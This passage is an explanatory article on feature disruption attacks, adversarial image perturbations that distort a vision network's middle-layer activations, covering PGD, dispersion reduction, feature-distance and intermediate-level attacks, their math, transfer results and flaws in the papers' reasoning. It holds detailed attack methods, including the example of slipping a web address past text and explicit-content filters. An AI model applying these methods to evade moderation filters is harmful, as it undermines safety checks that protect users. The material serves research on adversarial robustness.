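# Feature disruption attacks: adversarial images that distort a network's middle layers, and how far they transfer across vision tasks

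## Adversarial images, feature maps and the idea of a task-agnostic attack

A feature disruption attack alters an image slightly so that a neural network's intermediate computations go wrong. It is a type of adversarial attack, in which a change that a person would barely notice can make an image-recognition network give a wrong answer. Most adversarial attacks target the answer directly, for instance by pushing a classifier away from the label "dog". A feature disruption attack instead distorts the activations, the numbers that the middle layers compute on the way to the answer. Its advocates argue that one such image can fool many kinds of vision system, including classifiers, object detectors (which draw labelled boxes around things), semantic segmenters (which label every pixel) and captioners (which describe a picture in words). They reason that all of these systems compute much the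 same features in their earlier layers.

A task-agnostic attack would matter to anyone who relies on several automatic checks at once. *Enhancing Cross-Task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a criminal who embeds a web address in a pornographic image and has to get it past both a text reader and an explicit-content filter.

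### Computing an adversarial image

An adversarial image is a clean image x plus a perturbation δ, a pattern of small changes to the pixels. The attacker keeps δ within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 16 lets each value rise or fall by at most 16. The size of a perturbation does little harm by itself. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) built perturbations that cut one segmenter's score from 65.49 to 4.09. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, the score was 65.47.

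To find the right pattern, the attacker needs a network whose inner workings they can inspect, called the surrogate. The network that later receives the image is the target, and an image transfers if it also fools the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target fully and can use it as the surrogate. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows only the pretrained model that the target was built from.

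The standard procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), runs as follows against a classifier f and an image with the correct label y.

1. Start with δ at zero or at faint random noise, feed x + δ through the surrogate, and read off p, the probability that it assigns to y.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss, ℓ = −log p. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct label 90 per cent, and about 4.6 when it gives it 1 per cent.
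3. Compute the gradient of ℓ with respect to every pixel value, which tells the attacker whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
5. Clip any change that exceeds ε, and go back to the surrogate with the new δ.

Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, write the update in one line:

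$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\big)$$

The "projection" in projected gradient descent (PGD) is the clipping. The method is called descent even though the attacker here increases the loss. Lu and colleagues ran PGD with a budget of 16, using either 20 steps of size 1 or 100 steps of size 4. In the longer version, a pixel value that moves steadily in one direction reaches its limit after four steps, and the remaining steps revise the signs of the perturbation.

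Extra steps make PGD deadly to the surrogate but can spoil transfer, because the perturbation comes to fit one network's peculiarities. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, give a clear case with two classifiers, Inception-v3 as surrogate and Inception-v4 as target. A ten-step attack of this type drove the surrogate's accuracy to zero but left the target at 82.0 per cent. A single large step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), left the target at 62.5 per cent. Three stronger label-based attacks grew out of this problem, and they serve as the baselines for most feature disruption work:

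- MI-FGSM adds momentum, so that each step follows an accumulated total of past gradients and not only the latest one.
- DIM, the diverse inputs method, also resizes and pads the image at random before some of the steps.
- TI-DIM further averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image, in practice by blurring the gradient.

In the same test, MI-FGSM reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 47.1 per cent and DIM reduced it to 27.8 per cent. All of these attacks still need a correct label and a surrogate loss that uses it.

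### From pixels to a task head

Feature disruption attacks distort a network's intermediate feature maps, such as those of VGG-16, a classifier often used as the surrogate. VGG-16 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Its first layers slide small learned filters across the image. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs, and a layer's channels together form its feature map. Between groups of layers, the network halves the grid's height and width, while the number of channels tends to grow. The last layer of the third group, called conv3-3, has a feature map of 56 by 56 positions and 256 channels, or about 800,000 numbers. By the last layer of the fifth group, the grid is 14 by 14 with 512 channels. Channels in early layers mostly respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers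 to textures and parts of objects. The final layers use these features to compute 1,000 class scores.

An engineer who wants a detector can cut off those final layers and keep the rest as a backbone, the pretrained part that turns an image into features. The engineer then adds a task head, which turns the features into boxes and labels. A different head produces pixel masks or text. This approach is useful because drawing boxes and masks by hand is laborious, whereas ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs with one label each, already exists, and a backbone trained on it learns a wide range of visual patterns. The engineer then fine-tunes the whole network on a smaller set of images labeled with boxes or masks. Naseer and colleagues call this common practice and base their case for attacks across tasks on it.

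A system's task therefore doesn't determine its backbone, and systems with different tasks may use nearly the same one. An appendix to the 2019 preprint by Lu, Jia and colleagues lists the backbones of seven targets. The detectors RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN use ResNet-50, and the segmenters DeepLabv3 and FCN use ResNet-101. The other two detectors, YOLOv3 and SSD, use DarkNet-53 and MobileNet respectively. The surrogates were VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. None matches a target's backbone exactly, but ResNet-152 is a deeper version of the backbone in five of the seven, so success from that surrogate is weaker evidence of transfer to an unrelated network than success from VGG-16.

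### Reading the scores

The usual measure for classifiers is the fooling rate, for which Gu and colleagues give two definitions. The first is the percentage of images that the target misclassifies. The second counts only the images that fooled the surrogate, and is the percentage of those that also fool the target. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, 800 of them fool the surrogate, 400 of those 800 also fool the target, and 50 others fool only the target. The fooling rate is 45 per cent (450 of 1,000) by the first definition and 50 per cent (400 of 800) by the second.

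A detector's score must cover both location and class. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box sufficiently. Overlap is measured by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common threshold is 0.5. For one class, average precision summarises how many predicted boxes are correct and how many real objects the detector finds as its confidence threshold varies. Mean average precision, or mAP, averages this over all classes. Segmentation models are scored by mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, the number of pixels that both the prediction and the truth assign to that class is divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and the results are averaged over classes. A lower mAP or mIoU after an attack means a stronger attack.

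Lu and colleagues scored some attacks against the target's own output on the clean image, because not all ImageNet validation images have boxes or masks and Google's commercial vision service uses its own labels. The clean score in these tests is therefore always 100. The score under attack measures how far the output moved, even if the original answer was wrong, so it is not directly comparable with an ordinary mAP.

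### Three claims in one hypothesis

A feature disruption attack can keep the PGD loop and replace the cross-entropy loss with a quantity computed from a feature map. Dispersion reduction (DR), by Lu and colleagues, lowers the spread of the values in one feature map, while the attack by Naseer and colleagues pushes the features away from their clean values. Neither attack needs a label, so the attacker can compute the image without knowing the target's task, head or labels. This makes both attacks task-agnostic. The term doesn't imply that the image harms many tasks, which only tests on those tasks can show.

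The argument that it should do so appears in a few sentences of the introduction by Lu and colleagues. They hypothesise that low-level features "share many similarities" across vision models, and reason that once those features become useless, later layers can extract nothing "no matter what kind of CV task is at hand". Taken apart, this contains three claims:

1. Different networks compute similar features in their early and middle layers, so a perturbation that damages these features in the surrogate also damages them in the target.
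2. Damage at that depth carries through to the later layers.
3. Every task head needs the features that the attack has damaged.

Each could fail without the others. If a perturbation badly distorts the attacked layer of the surrogate but leaves the activations of an unrelated backbone close to their clean values, that is evidence against similar features. Weaker evidence is a target score that falls sharply when only the head differs but hardly at all when the backbone does. Success against an unrelated backbone does not prove that the features are similar, since the perturbation might simply degrade the image for any network. Testing shuffled perturbations of the same size, as Xie and colleagues did, helps to rule that out. They attributed transfer to basic principles that networks have in common, "such as local linearity", which is different from having the same features.

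The claim that damage carries through would be weaker if later feature maps recovered from a large change in the attacked one. In an example from Lu and colleagues, they do not recover, and an image computed by flattening conv3-3 of VGG-16 also distorts conv5-3, a later layer. But both layers are in the surrogate, where one would most expect the damage to spread. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) had argued earlier, in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, that contamination accumulates from layer to layer until the network errs. However, their loss rewards strong spurious activations at many layers at once, so their attack cannot show that damage at a single layer would spread on its own.

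A natural way to test whether all heads share this need is to damage one backbone and compare several heads on it. A head that kept most of its score would be a counterexample. Such a head is quite conceivable, because some detectors use feature maps from several depths, and a text recognizer may work with edges that are of little use to a dog classifier.

When the surrogate and target share a backbone, similar features are largely guaranteed, so a successful attack supports only the claims about later layers and heads. Attacking a target with an unrelated backbone tests all three claims at once. If that attack fails, the final score alone cannot show which claim was wrong.

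### Who crossed tasks first

Cross-task attacks predate DR. Xie and colleagues used a label-based loss. They assigned a random wrong label to every pixel or candidate box, then perturbed the image to raise that label's score above the correct label's. They also tested perturbations made for detectors on segmentation networks, and vice versa. Four of their results separate the effect of the task from the effect of the backbone.

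| Perturbation from | Target | Task | Backbone | Clean score | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG segmenter | VGG detector | different | same | 68.88 mAP | 56.33 mAP |
| ZFNet detector | VGG detector | same | different | 68.88 mAP | 66.63 mAP |
| VGG detector | VGG segmenter | different | same | 54.87 mIoU | 43.06 mIoU |
| AlexNet segmenter | VGG segmenter | same | different | 54.87 mIoU | 54.08 mIoU |

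The two targets lost 12.55 and 11.81 points to perturbations made on a network with the same backbone but a different task, and only 2.25 and 0.79 points to perturbations made on a network with the same task but a different backbone. Among the four networks tested (two detectors and two segmenters), the target lost less than four points in all ten pairings with different backbones. A ResNet-101 detector lost three to six points to any single perturbation, and fell from 80.20 to 64.52 only when Xie and colleagues added four perturbations together. The backbone therefore mattered far more than the task for label-based attacks. This is some evidence against the idea that all networks compute similar features, but it does not refute it, because a label loss may well exploit quirks near a network's output that a loss on the middle layers would not, and these perturbations were fainter than a budget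 of 16 permits.

Losses on features also predate DR. Mopuri and colleagues used one formula to attack recognition, segmentation and depth estimation (judging how far away each point in a scene is), but they computed each perturbation on a network for one task and presented it as transferable to other models for that task. Naseer and colleagues computed adversarial images from VGG-16 features and tested them across tasks, on classifiers, a detector and a segmenter. They called their algorithm the first of its kind.

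The first preprint on DR, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), did not claim to be the first work of its kind. The later preprint and the published paper described the work as "the first to study adversarial machine learning for cross-task attacks", which is too strong. The published paper cites Xie and colleagues for transfer between tasks but does not cite Naseer and colleagues. It also shares an author, Jianyu Wang, with the Xie paper. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that DR introduced a new loss and that Lu and colleagues tested it on text recognition and explicit-content detection, which neither earlier group had tested.

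## Flattening a feature map: dispersion reduction

Lu and colleagues took the idea of dispersion reduction (DR) from image contrast. Lowering a photograph's contrast moves every pixel towards an average grey, and if the contrast is low enough, nobody can make out the objects. They presumed that feature maps also have contrast, and that lowering it would stop a network from recognising objects. They measured a feature map's dispersion, meaning how widely its values spread, by the standard deviation because it is simple, and they mention the Gini coefficient as an alternative.

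Jia and colleagues state that the attack, if nothing stopped it, would give every element of the feature map the same value. Such a map would contain no information about what is where in the picture, so no task head could use it. In practice the perturbation budget stops the attack well before that point, so the case for DR depends on how a partly flattened map affects the layers after it.

### The algorithm line by line

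The attacker chooses a surrogate (a pretrained public classifier), a layer k, a budget ε and a number of steps T. They don't need to query the target or train a copy of it. The attack then runs as follows.

1. Set the adversarial image x′ equal to the clean image x.
2. Run x′ through the surrogate as far as layer k, and keep the feature map that comes out. The surrogate's later layers play no part in the attack.
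3. Treat the whole map as one list of n numbers, a₁ to aₙ, with mean ā, and compute its standard deviation. For conv3-3 of VGG-16, n is 802,816.
4. Compute the gradient of that standard deviation with respect to every pixel value.
5. Change the pixel values in the direction that lowers the standard deviation.
6. Clip any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original, and go back to line 2 until T steps are complete.

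The standard deviation in line 3 is

$$\mathrm{Std}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

Apart from the loss, this is the PGD loop, run downhill instead of uphill and without a label.

Against public detectors and segmenters, Lu and colleagues used a budget of 16, a step size of 4 and 100 steps. Line 5 of their printed algorithm subtracts the raw gradient, without taking its sign or scaling it by a step size. They probably moved each pixel value by 4 at each step according to the sign of its gradient, as in PGD, since they list the same step size for the baselines. Subtracting the raw gradient might barely change the image, because a single pixel value has little influence on the spread of 800,000 numbers.

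For Google's cloud services, they replaced the sign step with Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, at a learning rate of 0.05. Adam keeps running averages of each pixel value's past gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This makes each step roughly the size of the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. Jia and colleagues had made Adam part of the algorithm in the first preprint.

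This affects what we can conclude from the comparisons. In the cloud tests, the baselines MI-FGSM and DIM kept their sign steps, so DR differed from them in its optimiser as well as its loss. The tests on public models are better controlled, because the baselines also ran with 100 steps of size 4.

Lu and colleagues also ran the attacks for 20, 100 and 500 steps against four detectors. Extra steps can cause overfitting that spoils transfer between classifiers. The researchers saw no such overfitting with any attack, including the label-based ones, so DR was not unique in this. However, 20 steps of DR did more damage than 500 steps of any baseline.

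### The argument that the correct score must fall

Lu and colleagues explain why flattening should cause errors with a simplified classifier. Layer k produces the activations a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and a single linear layer turns them directly into logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. The logit of class c is a weighted sum of the activations:

$$y_c = w_c \cdot a = \sum_i w_{c,i}\,a_i$$

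When the classifier confidently picks the correct class, that class has by far the largest logit. Lu and colleagues infer that the weights for that class and the activations are "highly aligned", with large weights where the activations are large.

Now suppose that the attack could shift the activations directly, by a small amount α in the direction that lowers their standard deviation. (Lu and colleagues use the letter α for this shift as well as for the pixel step.) The gradient of the standard deviation is

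$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Std}(a)}{\partial a_i} = \frac{a_i-\bar a}{(n-1)\,\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

Activations above the mean go down and those below it go up, each in proportion to its distance from the mean. Multiplying these shifts by the weights gives the change in the correct logit:

$$\Delta y_c = -\alpha\,\frac{\sum_i w_{c,i}(a_i-\bar a)}{(n-1)\,\mathrm{Std}(a)} = -\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_c,a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

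The covariance, Cov, is positive when the weights tend to be high where the activations are high, and in that case the correct logit falls. Lu and colleagues add that α is roughly the size of the pixel perturbation times the network's sensitivity to it, so the fall could be large. They then extend the argument from logits to any activation that is useful for a task and large on natural images. They reason that flattening would always reduce such an activation, which is why they call the attack task-agnostic.

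The published formula gives the change as −2α√(n−1)·Cov/Std, which is too large by a factor of 2√(n−1), or 1,792 for conv3-3. Jia and colleagues had printed the gradient correctly in the first preprint. The error doesn't affect the sign, so the published formula still predicts a fall. But it also suggests that the fall grows with the size of the feature map, and the corrected formula contains no such factor.

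To illustrate the formula with an example that is not in the paper, let a = (5, 1, 1, 1) and w = (1, 0, 0, 0), so the correct logit is the first activation.

- The mean is 2 and the deviations from it are 3, −1, −1 and −1. Their squares add up to 12, and dividing by 3 and taking the root gives a standard deviation of 2.
- The covariance is 3 ÷ 3 = 1.
- With α = 1, the correct logit changes by −1 × 1 ÷ 2 = −0.5.

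The shifted activations are 4.5 and three values of about 1.17, so the correct logit has indeed dropped from 5 to 4.5.

### What a uniform shrink leaves intact

A classifier's answer depends on which logit is largest, but the argument above covers only one logit. The calculations in this part and the next, which are again independent of Lu and colleagues, show how much of the classifier's answer can survive.

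The shift in the derivation moves every activation the same fraction of the way to the mean. With α = 3 in the example, that fraction is a half, and (5, 1, 1, 1) becomes (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). Suppose these four activations are the logits of a four-class classifier. The correct logit has fallen from 5 to 3.5, as expected from the argument, but it is still the largest. The classifier's answer stays correct for any amount of shrinkage that stops before all four activations are equal.

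Halving each activation's distance from the mean also preserves the information in the map, because a later layer with suitable weights could double the distances and restore the original exactly. The claim that later layers can extract nothing useful is therefore literally true only of a completely flat map. A partly flattened map can still cause errors, because the later layers' weights are fixed and suit the original spread.

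Even in the simplified classifier, a uniform shrink can change the answer if another class has an advantage that doesn't depend on contrast. One such advantage is a bias, a constant that a linear layer adds to a logit and that the derivation omits. If the second class has a bias of 3, its logit on the clean image is 4, below the correct class's 5. After the halving, its logit is 4.5 and the correct class's is 3.5. A larger total weight is another such advantage. A class whose logit is the sum of the last three activations scores 3 on the clean image and 4.5 after the halving. A detector's "background" output could conceivably overtake an object class in this way.

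A large correct logit also doesn't guarantee that the weights and activations are aligned, so flattening may not lower it. The logit can be large because both are large on average, even if they don't tend to peak in the same places. For example, the weights (1, 2, 2, 2) give a logit of 11 on the clean activations. Their covariance with the activations is −1, so the shift with α = 1 raises the logit to 11.5. Such a case is plausible because many networks set negative activations to zero, which makes the average activation positive.

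### Which normalisation layers undo the shrink

Many networks contain layers that rescale activations, and some of these layers would cancel a uniform shrink altogether. Layer normalisation is the main case. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced it as an alternative to batch normalisation, which was already in wide use. For each input separately, it subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation:

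$$\hat a_i = \frac{a_i-\bar a}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here s² is the variance, computed by dividing by n rather than n − 1, and ϵ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This ϵ is unrelated to the perturbation budget. The layer then applies a learned scale and shift. If an attack halves every deviation from the mean, it also halves the standard deviation, so their quotient stays the same.

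Batch normalisation has a similar formula, but at test time it uses stored averages of each channel's mean and standard deviation from training, not values computed from the current image. An attack on one image can't change these averages, so the halved deviations stay halved, and batch normalisation does not by itself protect against the shrink. Ba and colleagues note that rescaling a single input leaves the output unchanged under layer normalisation but not under batch normalisation, and that batch normalisation with fixed statistics amounts to writing the original network with different parameters.

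The same contrast appears in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026), which has a quite different purpose. The paper replaces the variance in layer normalisation with its expected value over inputs, which turns the layer into a fixed multiplication and addition. Layer normalisation would then also preserve the shrink.

RMSNorm, from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), divides by the root mean square of the activations without subtracting their mean, so it restores only part of the lost contrast. The table shows the example after each kind of layer, without learned scales and shifts. For simplicity, the stored statistics are a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.73 in every channel.

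| Layer | Output for (5, 1, 1, 1) | Output for (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| RMSNorm | 1.89, 0.38, 0.38, 0.38 | 1.61, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| Batch normalisation, stored statistics | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.87, −0.29, −0.29, −0.29 |

The constant ϵ matters only when the map is almost flat. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as a typical value, whereas the variance of the halved activations is 0.75.

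Vision transformers divide an image into patches, represent each patch as a list of features called a token, and apply layer normalisation to each token. DR shrinks the activations towards the mean of the whole map, which multiplies every feature in a token by the same factor and adds the same constant. Layer normalisation removes both, even if the token's mean differs from the map's.

In most transformers, however, activations also travel along a shortcut that bypasses the normalisation. The shrink remains on the shortcut, where it makes the contribution of earlier layers smaller relative to that of later ones. So layer normalisation cancels the shrink for the computation inside a transformer block, but not for the network as a whole.

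Five of the seven public targets have ResNet backbones with batch normalisation, which would not undo a uniform shrinking of the feature map. This doesn't explain DR's success against them, because uniform shrinking alone may not change the ranking of the classes.

### How DR can still cause errors

The derivation does not carry over to the actual attack because an attacker controls pixels, not activations. VGG-16 takes 150,528 pixel values as input and conv3-3 has 802,816 activations, so the activation changes that small perturbations can produce span at most 150,528 of those 802,816 dimensions. A uniform shrink is one particular direction in the larger space, and there is no reason to expect that the attacker can produce it. The attacker must instead use a reachable change that lowers the standard deviation, which will usually affect some activations much more than others.

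This can be put in a formula. Let J be the matrix that records how strongly each activation responds to each pixel value. A small gradient step of size λ on the pixels changes the correct logit by approximately

$$\Delta y_c \approx -\lambda\; w_c^{\top} J J^{\top}\, \nabla_a \mathrm{Std}(a)$$

The derivation by Lu and colleagues in effect leaves out J Jᵀ. When that term is included, a positive covariance no longer guarantees that the correct logit falls. Suppose an image had only one pixel value, and raising it by 1 raised each of the last three activations by 1. The attack would raise the pixel value, changing the activations from (5, 1, 1, 1) to (5, 2, 2, 2). The standard deviation would drop from 2 to 1.5, but the correct logit would not change.

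Uneven changes can also do far more harm than the derivation suggests. The activations (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) and (1, 3, 1, 1) both have a standard deviation of 1, so their DR loss is the same. In the four-class example, however, only the second changes the answer to a wrong class. Layer normalisation would not correct this, because it would turn (1, 3, 1, 1) into (−0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58), which gives the wrong class the same lead that the correct class had on the clean image.

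Thresholds can also cause errors, even when the shrink is uniform. Most layers in these networks set an activation to zero if it falls below a certain level. For example, a later unit might output the first activation minus 4, or zero if the result is negative. On the clean image, the first activation is 5 and the unit outputs 1. After the halving, the first activation is 3.5 and the unit outputs zero, which changes everything that depends on it. Several layers of such units can turn a moderate loss of contrast into a different pattern of active features.

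Detectors usually apply a further threshold at the output, discarding boxes with low confidence. If the four activations are logits, the correct class has a probability of 95 per cent on the clean image and 71 per cent after the halving. A classifier would still give the right answer, but a detector that keeps only boxes above 80 per cent would report nothing. In sample images, Lu and colleagues observed that DR tends to make objects vanish from the output of detectors and segmenters, and that it works especially well on small objects. Lower confidence could explain this, although a few images aren't enough to establish the cause.

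### Which parts of the map have to be flattened

An experiment in the paper's supplement gives some evidence about where an attack has to distort the feature map. Lu and colleagues compared ordinary DR with two restricted versions, using 20 steps of size 1 on images from COCO, a standard set of photographs with labelled objects. One version computed the standard deviation over only the highest 20 per cent of the activations. The other computed it over only a box half the map's height and half its width, placed where the activations were highest, and changed only the corresponding area of the image.

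With VGG-16 as the surrogate, ordinary DR reduced the YOLOv3 detector to 21.19 mAP. The version with the box reduced it to 21.64, which suggests that most of the damage comes from the quarter of the image with the strongest responses. The version that flattens only the highest activations left the detector at 44.58. It makes the strong activations similar to one another but need not bring them closer to the weak ones, so the difference between strong and weak activations seems to matter more than the differences among the strong ones.

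ResNet-152 gave a similar pattern, but Inception-v3 did not. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, YOLOv3 scored 24.81 under ordinary DR, 29.22 with the box and 31.49 with the highest activations. For both segmenters, DeepLabv3 and FCN, flattening the highest activations was even more effective than flattening the box. So how much of the map an attacker has to flatten depends on the surrogate.

### Raising the spread also works

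The evidence hardest to reconcile with the derivation comes from Haleta, Likhomanov and Sokol (2021). In *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification*, they increased the standard deviation of a middle layer instead of reducing it, using the same budget of 16, and tested the images on classifiers, detectors and segmenters. Amplification did at least as much damage as reduction in most of their setups, with an advantage that ranged from marginal to considerable.

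If lower contrast harmed the network by lowering the correct logit, higher contrast should help it. Reversing the shift in the derivation reverses the sign of the result, so the correct logit should rise by α·Cov/Std. In the four-number example, doubling the spread gives (8, 0, 0, 0), and the correct class wins by more. The damage that Haleta and colleagues measured therefore can't come from this mechanism. Their result shows that disturbing the spread of a feature map can cause errors without it, though it may still contribute to DR.

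They attribute the damage to unfamiliar activations. The later layers were trained on activations with a typical spread, so an image that makes the spread much larger or smaller gives them inputs unlike any in training. They also suggest why amplification may work better. Some channels are negatively correlated, so one tends to be high where the other is low. Flattening has to bring these channels together, against their normal response, whereas amplification only has to push them further apart. They illustrate this with correlations from one layer of the network MobileNetV2, so the explanation is plausible but not yet tested.

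The two attacks also change the image's appearance in different ways. Haleta and colleagues describe the DR images as having bleak, grey zones, a little like the output of a low-resolution camera, while amplification produces brighter colours. The grey zones may mean that DR lowers the contrast of the feature map partly by lowering the contrast of the image itself. Such an image would be harder for any network to recognise, even one whose features did not resemble the surrogate's.

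## Pushing features away from their clean values

Either reducing or raising the spread of a feature map causes errors, so an attacker may not need to choose a target for the map, as long as it ends up far from the values the later layers normally receive. Naseer and colleagues built their 2018 attack on this simpler aim. It records the clean image's feature map, then searches within the budget for an image whose feature map is as far from the clean one as possible.

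### A distance in VGG features

The idea came from perceptual metrics, which estimate how different two pictures look by comparing their feature maps in a VGG network. This distance agrees well with human perception, and minimising it helps restore blurred photographs. Naseer and colleagues reasoned that an attack should maximise it. They had also found a possible reason why extra steps reduce transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. I-FGSM (PGD started from the clean image) distorted the features less the longer it ran, whereas MI-FGSM maintained its distortion. Two attacks on one pair of networks can't show that distortion causes transfer, but the results gave a reason to try increasing distortion directly.

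The attack solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \lVert f_k(x')-f_k(x)\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where f_k(x) is the feature map of layer k, and the condition keeps every pixel value within the budget. Naseer and colleagues used conv3-3 of VGG-16, the layer that Lu and colleagues later flattened. The attack first adds random noise and then takes up to 100 gradient steps. In the printed algorithm, each step is as large as the whole budget of 16. A pixel value at its upper limit therefore returns to its clean value when its gradient changes sign, and needs a second step in that direction to reach the lower limit.

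The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that four classifiers still got right under attacks with a budget of 16. DIM is the strongest label-based attack that Naseer and colleagues ran themselves.

| Target | Clean | DIM from Inception-v3 | DIM from VGG-16 | Feature distance from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 97.7 | 27.8 | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100.0 | 34.6 | 19.7 | 13.6 |
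| ResNet-152 | 96.1 | 42.1 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| VGG-19 | 85.5 | 40.2 | 0.6 | 4.5 |

Much of the improvement comes from the surrogate. Moving DIM from Inception-v3 to VGG-16 lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 21.5 points, and replacing DIM's loss with the feature distance lowered it by only another 5. Against VGG-19, which is very similar to VGG-16, the label-based attack was stronger. Naseer and colleagues say that Inception and ResNet surrogates don't allow enough distortion within the budget for this type of attack. DR works from Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, so the limitation applies to the distance loss, not to every attack on middle layers.

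The advantage over label-based attacks also disappeared on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With a small convolutional network as the surrogate and a budget of 8, the feature-distance attack cut a ResNet's accuracy from 80.56 to 23.98 per cent, but the label-based MI-FGSM cut it to 16.56 per cent.

For the other two tasks, Naseer and colleagues attacked the RetinaNet detector on COCO photographs and the SegNet-Basic segmenter on 233 frames from driving videos. RetinaNet fell from 53.78 mAP to 22.75 with a budget of 8, and to 5.16 with a budget of 16. SegNet-Basic labelled 79.70 per cent of pixels correctly on clean frames, 52.48 per cent with a budget of 8 and 32.59 per cent with a budget of 16. These losses are large for an attack that used no boxes or masks. But Naseer and colleagues didn't test a label-based attack or random noise on either model, so we can't tell how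 much of the damage is due to the feature loss.

### Why a distance attack needs a push

The random noise in the first step is essential. Let δ be the perturbation and J, as before, the matrix of the activations' responses to pixel changes. The squared distance and its gradient are

$$L(\delta)=\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert^2,\qquad \nabla L = 2J^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)$$

On the clean image, δ is zero and the two feature maps are identical, so the gradient of the squared distance between them is zero. Steps along the gradient's sign would therefore leave the image unchanged, no matter how many the attack took. The unsquared distance in the printed algorithm has no defined gradient at that point, so it gives no direction either.

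Cosine similarity, another common choice, has the same problem. It measures the angle between two feature maps when each is treated as one long list of numbers, and an attacker tries to lower it. If a is the clean map and b the attacked one, then

$$\frac{\partial \cos(a,b)}{\partial b}=\frac{1}{\lVert b\rVert}\left(\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}-\cos(a,b)\,\frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert}\right)$$

When b equals a, the cosine is 1 and the two terms cancel.

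DR needs no initial push because a clean feature map already has a spread to reduce. For example, the standard deviation of the activations (5, 1, 1, 1) has a nonzero gradient, (0.5, −0.17, −0.17, −0.17).

Starting from noise gives a distance attack a nonzero gradient, but the direction it follows is arbitrary. For a small δ, the squared distance is roughly ‖Jδ‖², which is the same for δ and −δ, so reversing the noise reverses the attack's initial direction without favoring either one. TAP, an earlier attack by Zhou and others, avoids this problem by adding a cross-entropy loss to its feature distance. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is usually nonzero on the clean image, but computing it requires a label.

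A small calculation, not taken from these papers, shows how the losses differ. It uses the earlier four-class example, in which the first class is correct.

| Feature map | Answer | Standard deviation | Squared distance from clean | Cosine similarity to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 1, 1), clean | correct | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | correct | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| (1, 3, 1, 1) | wrong | 1 | 20 | 0.55 |
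| (9, 1, 1, 1) | correct | 4 | 16 | 0.99 |

Unlike DR, both the distance and the cosine separate the harmless shrink in the second row from the harmful swap in the third. The last row makes the correct class win by more, but its squared distance is still large, so a distance attack could use its budget to strengthen the right answer. The cosine is less prone to this error because it ignores the overall size of the map, and the last row mostly enlarges existing values.

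### Enlarging the displacement from an earlier attack

An attacker can push the features in a more informative direction than noise provides. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) describes the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which takes this direction from an existing adversarial image. ILA has three stages.

1. Run an ordinary attack, such as ten steps of I-FGSM, to obtain a first adversarial image x′.
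2. Record how far it moved the features at a chosen layer, Δ′ = f(x′) − f(x). This displacement is the guide.
3. Return to the clean image and search for a new image x″ whose own displacement, Δ″ = f(x″) − f(x), extends as far as possible in the direction of the guide.

The loss to minimise in the third stage is the negative dot product of the two displacements, which Huang and colleagues call the projection loss:

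$$L=-\,\Delta''\cdot\Delta'$$

Its gradient on the clean image is −JᵀΔ′, which is generally not zero, so the search can start there.

Huang and colleagues assume that the first attack found a useful direction but not the best one, since its images transfer far better than random noise. They accept a somewhat different direction in exchange for a larger displacement in feature space. This displacement can grow while the pixel changes stay within the budget. The same exchange is impossible in pixel space, because a larger perturbation there is more visible.

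The projection loss scores a new displacement by its dot product with the guide. Suppose the guide is (2, 1). A displacement of (3, 1.5) points in exactly the same direction and scores 7.5. A displacement of (6, 0) points 27 degrees away from the guide but scores 12 because it is longer. A displacement of (0, 6) is just as long as (6, 0) but scores only 6 because it points further from the guide. A plain distance loss would give the last two the same score.

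A second version sets the balance between size and direction with a weight α:

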